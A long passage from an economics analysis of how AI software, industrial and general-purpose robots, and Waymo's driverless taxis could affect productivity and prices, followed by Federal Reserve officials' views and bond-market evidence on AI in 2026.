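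Small scale is another obstacle to adoption, because an AI system that inspects products costs about the same to set up whether a factory makes a thousand units or a million. McElheran and colleagues found that a lack of AI skills made no clear difference to adoption at workshops that make varied, one-off orders, perhaps because their work repeats too little for the software to learn from. Many builders also do work that repeats little, since each site has different ground, neighbours and weather.

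Language models weaken this argument somewhat, because a small builder can use one without collecting any data first. A builder with six employees can afford software that compares suppliers' quotes or checks drawings against the building code, though it can't afford a full-time estimator or lawyer. If such software lets small firms take on larger jobs, it could also increase competition.

AI software could also speed up building permits. Suppose an office can do 100 reviews a month and sends back 40% of applications once for corrections. Each permit then takes 1.4 reviews on average, and the office issues about 71 a month. If software finds the mistakes before the applications are submitted, the same staff can issue 100 a month. A builder who pays 8% interest on $300,000 saves $2,000 for each month of delay avoided.

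However, opponents of a project can use the same software to write longer objections, and more people may apply if applications cost less to prepare. An office that used to receive 70 applications a month might receive 150, and its queue would grow even though each review had become easier.

Software can therefore help most where delays come from a shortage of expertise. It can't make a second home legal on a plot zoned for one, though it might help residents or politicians argue for changing the rule. Comparing towns would help show which limit matters more. If towns that introduce AI permit checks approve homes faster but don't approve more of them, zoning or a shortage of builders is probably holding back homebuilding more than slow permitting is.

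## Evidence from robots and driverless vehicles

AI software can lower a builder's office costs, but someone still has to lay the bricks. Physical work will become cheap only if AI can control machines that do it, such as robots and driverless vehicles. Factories have used robots for more than half a century, so economists can already measure how older robots affected productivity and prices.

### Lower prices from older robots

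In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that growing robot use added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raised total factor productivity (TFP) and lowered the industries' output prices. The labour productivity gain is about as large as the one steam engines and railways together brought Britain in their best two decades.

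A fast-growing industry may buy robots because it is growing, which would make robots look more effective than they are. Graetz and Michaels therefore used differences in how well each industry's tasks suit robots. A car plant has far more welding to automate than a power company, however fast either is growing. But industries that suit robots may also suit other new machinery, so the estimate could still overstate the effect of robots. Using data from nine countries, Kromann, Malchow-Møller and colleagues also found that robots raise TFP in *Automation and Productivity* (2019).

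An early summary, Graetz and Michaels' *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity* (2015), reports that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked. According to the engineering magazine Drives & Controls, their explanation is that robots reduce the hours needed for each product, which lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more and manufacturers hire people to meet the extra demand. Low- and middle-skilled workers may still have lost jobs.

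These were falls in relative prices, and the general price level in these countries kept rising.

### Where five million robots work

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. China installed 59% of them and the United States about 6%. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

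The number of robots in use grew 9% in 2025. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and South Korea's figure at 1,066. If the number of robots keeps growing 9% a year and the number of factory workers stays the same, the world average would take about 23 years to reach South Korea's level.

Robots also remain concentrated in a few industries. According to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics, cars, and metal and machinery together took 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Few robots work on building sites, where little stays in place from day to day.

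### From fixed programs to general-purpose control

A traditional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. That works well when parts always arrive in the same position, but the set-up is expensive. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values the market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about $30,000 per robot. If programming, grippers and safety fences add $70,000, that set-up costs $1.75 an hour for a robot that does one job for 40,000 hours, but $140 an hour for a workshop that needs the job done for only 500 hours.

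General-purpose control could remove most of that cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that language models can increasingly plan a robot's actions, and that models trained on recordings of people operating robots remotely can control its detailed movements. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If a robot could learn a new job from a spoken instruction or an hour of demonstrations, small workshops and builders could afford to use one.

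A video of a robot folding laundry doesn't show how many attempts failed or how long each took. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) judge that most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work. Customers mostly buy them for research or marketing.

Small differences in reliability have large effects on cost. Suppose a robot packs 60 boxes an hour and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure.

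| Boxes packed correctly | Failures per hour | Human time per robot-hour | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 95% | 3 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 3 minutes | 20 |

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time still takes up half of someone's working day, even if it looks impressive in a demonstration. Useful tests would therefore run robots for whole shifts in unfamiliar kitchens or warehouses and record every failure.

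### The cost of an hour of robot work

To compare a robot with a worker, we can calculate what it costs to get as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out maintenance and supervision and assumes the robot works as fast as the person. The price is realistic, though. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

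| | Purchase and set-up | Maintenance | Energy | Supervision | Speed | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed arm on one long job | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $1.50 | 1 | $4.70 |
| Reliable general-purpose robot | $1.20 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | 1 | $3.30 |
| Half-speed robot, four per supervisor | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $7.50 | 0.5 | $24.20 |
| Slower robot, two per supervisor | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $15.00 | 0.3 | $65.30 |

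*Illustrative. General-purpose robots cost $30,000 and last 25,000 hours in the second row and 10,000 in the last two. Supervisors cost $30 an hour, and each looks after 20 robots in the first two rows.*

The same $30,000 machine can therefore cost a tenth as much as a worker or twice as much, depending on how well its software works. In the third row, halving the robot's price lowers the cost of an hour's work by only 12%. Doubling the number of robots per supervisor lowers it by 31%, and doubling the robot's speed without increasing its failures per hour lowers it by half. Better AI could thus reduce the cost of physical labour more than cheaper hardware would.

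### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a physical service performed by AI and sold to the public. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026 it operated in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly by $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week that autumn, but Waymo's drove about seven times as many nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

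California's regulator publishes detailed data on Waymo's service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 51,000 rides a day in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is once in almost 14 hours of driving. If helping took two minutes each time, one person could in principle help about 400 cars. The cars therefore need far less supervision than the early robots in the table.

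The remaining costs are mostly for the car and the people who clean, charge and repair it.

| Cost per mile driven | Human driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Driver ($25 an hour at 15 miles an hour) | $1.67 | – |
| Car | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Energy, repairs, cleaning and insurance | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Depot and remote staff | – | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$2.17** | **$1.25** |
| **Per mile with a passenger** | **$4.17** | **$2.40** |

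*Illustrative assumptions, not company figures. The last row assumes that cars carry a passenger for 52% of their miles, as Waymo's did in California in the third quarter of 2026.*

On these assumptions, a driverless ride costs 42% less to provide, before research and company overheads. The saving depends on how long the car lasts. A $150,000 car costs 50 cents a mile if it lasts 300,000 miles. If it lasts 100,000, it costs $1.50 a mile, and the driverless ride would cost more than one with a human driver.

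Empty miles also raise costs. In California, the share of Waymo's miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. At $1.25 per mile driven, that raises the cost of each mile with a passenger from $2.12 to $2.40. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or may have been preparing to serve new areas.

### Why fares haven't fallen much

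Waymo charges more than its human-driven rivals. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, collected the fares below in San Francisco, and Axios published them in *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (January 2026).

| Service | Average fare |
|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 |
| Uber | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $15.47 |
| Tesla | $8.17 |

Tesla's fare is weak evidence of what driverless rides cost, because its cars in San Francisco still carried a human safety driver, according to Obi (2026), and Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox may charge more than Uber.

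Waymo's price premium over Uber and Lyft has shrunk. In spring 2025 its average ride cost 31% more than Uber's and 41% more than Lyft's, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. By January 2026 the gaps were 13% and 27%. Sherwood News' *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* attributes the change both to lower Waymo fares and to higher fares at Uber and Lyft, so passengers gained less than if Waymo's cuts alone had narrowed the gaps.

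Waymo has had little reason to undercut its rivals. In the same 2025 study, 70% of riders who had tried Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and 42.7% of everyone surveyed said they would pay extra for a driverless ride. Waymo also has too few cars to serve most of the market. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* ("Waymo has taken up to 19% of the taxi market in large US cities"), cites an estimate that driverless taxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Fares still depend largely on human drivers' costs, as in the earlier example of the one accounting firm with AI.

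It's also unclear how large a saving Waymo could pass on to riders. Asplund estimates in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that Waymo had annualized revenue of $355 million in February 2026. Interest on $5 billion at 7% would come to $350 million a year. Rides have grown since then, but Waymo also has to pay for its cars and research.

Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could have contributed, but the decline shows that drivers' earnings can fall without a matching fall in fares.

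Even much cheaper taxis would have only a small direct effect on the general price level. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports a McKinsey forecast that the world robotaxi market will reach up to $430 billion in 2035, about 0.4% of today's world output. The effect would be larger if the same technology drove trucks and delivery vans, because their costs are part of the price of most goods.

### Warehouses

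Warehouses suit robots better than most workplaces because the owner controls the layout. Companies worldwide bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. The largest group was transport and logistics robots, at 117,000, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Many of these carry shelves or pallets, while people do the difficult grasping.

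Suppose a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour and picks 100 items an hour, spending half the time walking. Labour costs 25 cents per item. If robots bring the shelves to the worker, the rate could double to 200 items an hour. With six robots at $1 an hour each, the combined cost of labour and robots would fall to 15.5 cents per item. The warehouse would save 38% of its picking cost, but that is only about 0.5% of the price of a $20 product.

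A robot that also picked the items could save at most another 12.5 cents, the remaining labour cost. Large price falls for physical goods would require robots at every stage, including mining, manufacturing and trucking.

### How fast robot numbers could grow

Unlike a copy of software, each additional robot has to be built in a factory from parts. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing.

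| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future because it starts from a tiny base and few of the robots do productive work. Four-legged robots may be a better guide, since companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges for its robots.

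Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Gearboxes would probably run short first. Robots need precise ones, called reducers, to turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. A basic humanoid uses six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any. Servo motors would run short at about 4.5 million humanoids. Batteries for 10 million humanoids, at two kilowatt-hours each, would take only 1% of current production. These figures assume today's supply, which Denain and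 Rivière expect manufacturers to expand.

These estimates cover parts but not raw materials. Robot motors commonly contain rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China, so export restrictions could slow robot production elsewhere even if the minerals are plentiful.

Wars show how fast production can grow when demand jumps. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. But the synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build even with huge government spending. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

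Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed would supply as many hours as about 40 million full-time workers, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. Each year's production would add another 1%. That would transform some industries by the early 2030s, but it wouldn't make physical labour abundant everywhere.

Training data is a further limit, because robots have no equivalent of the huge archive of text that language models learned from. Companies can pay people to create this data by operating robots. A thousand operators working 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour would record two million hours of robot work for $60 million, plus the cost of the robots. That is cheap compared with a data centre, but nobody knows how many hours are enough, or how varied the recordings must be for a robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

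### The case for an industrial explosion

Robots could also build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2025 that this could lead to an "industrial explosion", in which production grows ever faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases. First, AI directs human workers, so people with little training can do skilled jobs. Then robots and factories become able to copy themselves without human labour. Finally, machines build products atom by atom.

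They also discuss the case for output doubling every week. No one has built a general-purpose machine that works atom by atom, so this is much more speculative than the first two phases.

Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One likely reason is that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second team of researchers may discover many of the same things as the first.

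Binder estimates the speed of the second phase without assuming any new science. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each held. He then supposes that robots and computer chips replace human workers, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

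Growth is slow today partly because new factories need workers, and few are available. People consume about four fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could staff the factories, more investment would be worthwhile. Binder finds that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

The earlier growth formula gives a rough check. Jones and Tonetti's figures are $0.40 of output a year per dollar of capital, with 5% of capital wearing out each year. At those rates, an economy that invested all its output would grow 35% a year and double in about 2.3 years. Binder's economy grows faster, presumably because it makes mostly machinery and materials and doesn't have to copy houses, shops and offices. Both calculations imply extraordinary growth if robots can do all the work.

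In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double because the world starts with few autonomous robots. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Memory prices rose in a similar way during the AI build-out, but this increase would affect far more products. Prices of manufactured goods would fall relative to human services only once the new factories were producing.

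### Objections to rapid growth

Binder assumes AI that can do all human work, and he acknowledges that current systems aren't close. Evidence from today's robots can't refute his argument, because it is about what would happen after such AI arrives. But for the same reason, we can't use his argument to predict when physical goods will get cheaper.

Tasks that robots can't do may also slow growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That argument works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but a former accountant would need years of training to certify a high-voltage substation, so a few skilled trades could hold back growth long before the 20-fold limit. Kording and Marinescu expect robot costs to fall much more slowly than AI costs, which would also lengthen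 the transition.

Supply chains may be less flexible than Binder's tables suggest. The tables group thousands of products into each industry, so a shortage of one type of gearbox doesn't appear in them. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that such shortages would delay growth by a few years rather than prevent it.

Electricity generation would grow more slowly than robot production at first, because power plants and grids require so much equipment. In Binder's simulation, generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Without fossil fuels, he expects the automated economy to double roughly every two years instead of every year. US grid operators already struggle to supply new data centres, so four years looks optimistic for the United States, though perhaps less so for countries that build power plants faster.

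Regulators can also slow deployment, particularly where machines share space with the public. Waymo and Uber are lobbying over how quickly US regulators should approve driverless taxis, and Uber favours a staged introduction, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Safety problems can affect a whole fleet at once because the cars run the same software. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell over the summer. Robots in fenced factories need much less permission, so rapid growth could begin there before it begins in homes and on streets.

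Binder thinks regulation can't stop the process for long, because countries that allow robots would become much richer than those that don't. That may be true of factories making goods for export, but it's less persuasive for housebuilding or nursing, because that work has to be done locally.

Demand could also be a limit if people lose their wages and can't afford what the robots make. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so many needs are still unmet. Spending on new factories could keep demand high in the early years, but after that demand would depend largely on who owned the robots and whether governments shared the income.

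### Signs of fast or slow spread

Several figures could show within a few years whether robots are spreading quickly.

| Measure | Latest figure | Slow spread | Fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fleet at the end of 2027 | 4,000 (October 2026) | Under 10,000 | 20,000 or more |
| Driverless fares | Above Uber and Lyft | Stay close to human-driven fares | Fall well below them without subsidies |
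| Industrial robots installed in 2029 | Over 600,000 (2025) | About 800,000, as the IFR expects | Well over a million |
| Who buys humanoids | Mostly research and marketing | No change | Factories and warehouses place repeat orders |
| Production of reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | Doubles by 2028 | On course for a tenfold rise by 2030 |
| China's robots outside its three main industries | 28% of installations | Little change | Share rises as total installations soar |

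*The thresholds are rough judgements.*

Repeat orders are probably the most informative evidence, because a company that has used robots for a year knows how often they fail and how much supervision they need. Machinery prices would be a poor guide because, if Binder is right, they would rise in the early years of rapid adoption. More expensive robots and gearboxes therefore wouldn't show that automation had stalled.

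## Surveys, forecasts and financial markets

Economists, executives and investors have to make decisions long before anyone knows how well AI or robots will work. Their forecasts are weak evidence about the distant future, but they show what informed people expect over the next few years.

### Economists and executives

In early 2026, soon after President Trump nominated Warsh to lead the Fed, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked 45 economists about Warsh's claim that AI would make room for rate cuts. Almost 60% expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*, which quotes the Financial Times.

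That is a fairly direct rejection of Warsh's case for early cuts, but much weaker evidence about productivity. An economist could expect AI to double productivity growth by 2035 and still give this answer, either because little would happen by 2028 or because the Fed would keep inflation near 2% regardless of AI. The threshold is also small enough for the build-out to offset. Zandi later estimated that AI was adding about 0.2 points to inflation, which would cancel the largest effect most of the panel expected.

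In a World Economic Forum survey reported around June 2026, chief economists thought most sectors were another two years away from notable productivity gains from AI. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* notes that this was a longer wait than they had expected at the start of the year, about five months earlier. Their expected date had moved back by more than those five months or so.

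Ivan Yotzov, Steven Davis and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

That is just under 0.5 percentage points a year, about seven times Acemoglu's ceiling and a third of Goldman Sachs's forecast. If wages and margins grew as before, it would slow price growth by the same amount. Executives probably know less about their rivals' plans than their own, and rivals' plans will largely determine how much of the saving customers get. The reports from Italian firms that expected smaller price increases after adopting AI are closer to direct evidence on prices, though they too describe intentions.

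Forecasters have a poor record on productivity and have erred in both directions. Musalem notes that the Fed overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s, which helped inflation take hold. In the late 1990s, Fed economists underestimated productivity growth, and afterwards Jorgenson and colleagues expected the boom to last longer than it did. This record is a reason to distrust precise forecasts, but we can't infer from it whether today's are too high or too low.

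### Warsh's change of emphasis

Around the time of his nomination, Warsh called AI "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes". But at Jackson Hole in August, he asked whether AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He said that advice from his new task force on productivity and jobs would not affect current rate decisions.

ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reports that Warsh went further in October, telling a conference in Bangkok that AI spending was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side". This is similar to the St. Louis Fed's simulation, in which people spend the gains before they arrive. Warsh still expected AI to create wealth eventually, after a "very bumpy" path.

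At a Fed conference in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh warned that AI could cause widespread job losses, or a steep fall in share prices if investments in it disappoint. AP noted that he didn't mention inflation. He also suggested that AI might speed up the generation of ideas, which could keep growth well above its long-run average. That would probably raise the neutral rate, so his optimism about growth is no longer much of an argument for low interest rates.

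Fed speeches and documents now often call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", because of the same executive order that changed the Census Bureau's survey question. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) uses the term for its sessions on how firms adopt the technology, but Jefferson still said "AI" three days after the conference.

### Other central bankers

Fed governor Lisa Cook has given the most specific timetable. In September she predicted "modest disinflation within the next few years", but she didn't expect it in time to offset broader price increases later in 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

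Cook thinks the Fed's response should depend on which prices are rising. If AI companies bid up the price of chips, supply should eventually catch up, and higher interest rates would affect the whole economy to address a problem in one sector. But data centres also use electricians and power that other businesses need. When those get more expensive, costs rise well beyond AI, and the Fed has more reason to raise rates.

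A few days later, Cook named AI's inflationary push as one of her main concerns for 2027. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) also reports her doubts about the Fed's traditional practice of ignoring supply shocks. Ignoring them makes sense if each shock soon passes, since higher interest rates can't produce more oil, but it works less well when shocks come often and their effects last.

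The other officials mostly agree about the present but differ in how confident they are about the future. Schneider reported that Jefferson has given no date for when productivity gains might bring relief. Musalem calls himself an optimist about AI but wants to see the gains in national data first.

Musalem's caution rests partly on a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. His staff used it to estimate a 25% probability that the United States was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026. Productivity has since grown faster, so the probability may now be higher. However, such a model needs several quarters of strong growth to distinguish a new trend from noise, so it will detect a real boom late.

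Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, sounds more enthusiastic. In Daly (2026), *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, she described "a technology-driven growth boom". Her chart of ten-year average productivity growth shows a large rise from electrification and a smaller one from the internet. AI doesn't yet match electrification on this chart, and it could hardly do so this early. Even if AI had raised productivity growth by a full percentage point for the past two years, the ten-year average would be only 0.2 points higher.

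In May, Daly said companies had told her they hadn't seen the productivity gains yet. That matches what executives told Yotzov and colleagues, and it makes her "growth boom" look more like an investment boom so far.

In the Hoover Institution's *AI And The Euro-Area Economy* (2026), an interview recorded in August, Philip Lane of the European Central Bank's executive board discussed why Europe lags the United States in AI, including the roles of regulation and venture capital. A region that builds fewer data centres should get less of the extra demand, but its phone buyers still pay the world price of memory. If its firms adopt AI later, any disinflation from higher productivity will also come later.

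### The October rate decision

The Fed unanimously raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September 2026, its first increase since 2023. On 28 October it held the rate at 3.75–4%. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, explained that inflation was too high but that more information would help the committee decide what to do next. He said credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, as the Fed would have expected.

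Warsh treated AI mainly as a source of demand. He said investment was at a historically high share of GDP, led by technology, and business investment had probably grown at a double-digit rate in the third quarter. He also called productivity growth strong, but he didn't offer that as a reason to hold or cut rates.

Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase. The meeting came six days before the midterm elections (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The committee meets again on 8 and 9 December.

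Officials' votes are probably better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches, because a vote for the wrong rate has consequences. In September the whole committee, including Warsh, voted to restrain spending instead of waiting for AI to lower inflation. Someone who expected large productivity gains in 2030 could reasonably have cast the same vote, so it doesn't show that the committee doubts AI's long-run effects.

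### Officials' incentives

Warsh made his strongest claims about disinflation when he was seeking a job from a president who wanted lower rates. He became more cautious once he was responsible for controlling inflation. The change may simply reflect new data, since the war with Iran and the memory shortage both worsened inflation during 2026, but it is a good reason to give his earlier claims less weight.

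Officials also have an incentive to blame AI. US inflation has been above target for more than five and a half years, and a surge in data centre spending is a more comfortable explanation than a mistake by the Fed. Musalem says policymakers in the 1970s blamed inflation on oil and other outside forces while their own policy let it continue. Chip and memory prices are evidence that AI's effect is real this time, but not that it is as large as some officials suggest.

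All three members of the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs have ties to companies that gain if people expect a lot from AI. According to Irwin, the members are Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford to work with Anthropic. They also know the technology well, and Jones's research on weak links is one of the main reasons to expect slow growth. The task force's recommendations are due by the end of 2026 and will be easier to judge if it publishes the evidence behind them.

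### What short-term interest rates reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be honest. After the October meeting, swap prices implied an 83% chance of a rate increase in December, down from about 95% before the meeting (Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*).

The yield on two-year US government bonds also fell by as much as 0.11 percentage points while Warsh was answering questions. A two-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the period, plus some compensation for risk. The yield would fall by 0.11 points if investors lowered their forecast of the Fed's rate by a quarter of a point for about ten and a half of the next 24 months.

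These prices help predict the Fed's decisions at its next few meetings, but they contain almost no information about AI's effects in the 2030s. They can also change quickly. In mid-October, the implied chance that the Fed would hold its rate that month rose from about 55% to 86% in two days.

What officials say also influences market and survey forecasts. At Jackson Hole, Warsh called this a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which investors watch the Fed for clues while the Fed watches market prices. He cited work by Eric Engstrom suggesting that market and survey forecasts are too slow to move away from the Fed's own published projections. When investors and officials agree that AI will lower inflation later, their agreement may therefore reflect one shared judgement rather than two independent ones.

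### Why long-term yields are hard to read

Long-term bonds cover a more useful period. Their yields combine expected inflation, expected interest rates after inflation, and compensation for risk. Investors can separate the first two by comparing ordinary government bonds with bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.5% and an inflation-protected one yields 2.2%, investors expect inflation of about 2.3% a year. This estimate is approximate because the gap between the yields also reflects the risk of an inflation surprise and how easily each bond can be sold.

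Musalem said in May that longer-term inflation expectations were drifting higher, while Warsh described them in October as anchored. Neither description would fit if investors expected the 8–15% annual price falls that Khosla's forecasts imply.

What investors think about growth is harder to work out, because opposite beliefs about AI can move yields in the same direction.

| What investors come to expect | Yield after inflation | Expected inflation | Ordinary yield |
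|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth for decades and the Fed meets its target | Up | Same | Up |
| The build-out raises prices and the Fed reacts slowly | Same or down | Up | Probably up |
| AI moves income from workers to people who save more | Down | Same or down | Down |
| AI disappoints and companies stop building data centres | Down | Down | Down |

*Likely direction of change, if nothing else happens.*

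A fall in long-term yields could mean that investors expect AI to replace many workers, or expect it to fail. Yields also respond to government deficits, wars and demand from foreign central banks.

A small chance of explosive growth would be especially hard to detect. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI makes consumption grow four percentage points a year faster for decades. If they were certain of that growth, the yield after inflation would rise by six points, using the multiple of 1.5 from Abo-Zaid's calibration. A 10% chance might raise it by roughly 0.6 points, which a change in the budget deficit could easily hide.

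Event studies are meant to avoid this problem by comparing yields just before and after a piece of news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) does this for major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

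If each release had convinced investors that growth was about to speed up, we would expect yields to have risen, but they fell. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. People have less reason to save if they expect human extinction or extreme abundance, because they either won't be alive to spend the money or won't need it. If a release makes both outcomes seem less likely, people save more and yields fall.

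The result also depends on what investors had expected. A very capable model can lower yields if investors had expected an even better one. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news can also move bond prices over several weeks. The study is reasonable evidence that investors weren't pricing in an imminent growth explosion in 2023 and 2024, but the models released then were far weaker than today's.

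### Share prices

Share prices are an even less direct guide to consumer prices, because they depend on the profits shareholders expect. If competition forced companies to pass nearly all of AI's savings on to buyers, AI could transform the economy while shares in AI companies did badly. High share prices could mean that investors expect AI companies to keep most of the gain.

An index of 50 AI-related companies fell by as much as 10% in October 2026. Levin attributes this to fears that revenue growth would slow and that data centre companies would struggle to borrow. In August, Warsh had cited reports that annualised sales at the two leading labs had risen more than sixfold in a year, to over $100 billion, so growth could slow a great deal and still be fast.

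Levin thinks a slowdown in AI investment might help the Fed, because it would free factory space to make memory for phones and computers. New memory factories are also due to open in 2027 and 2028. Inflation could then fall while confidence in AI was collapsing.
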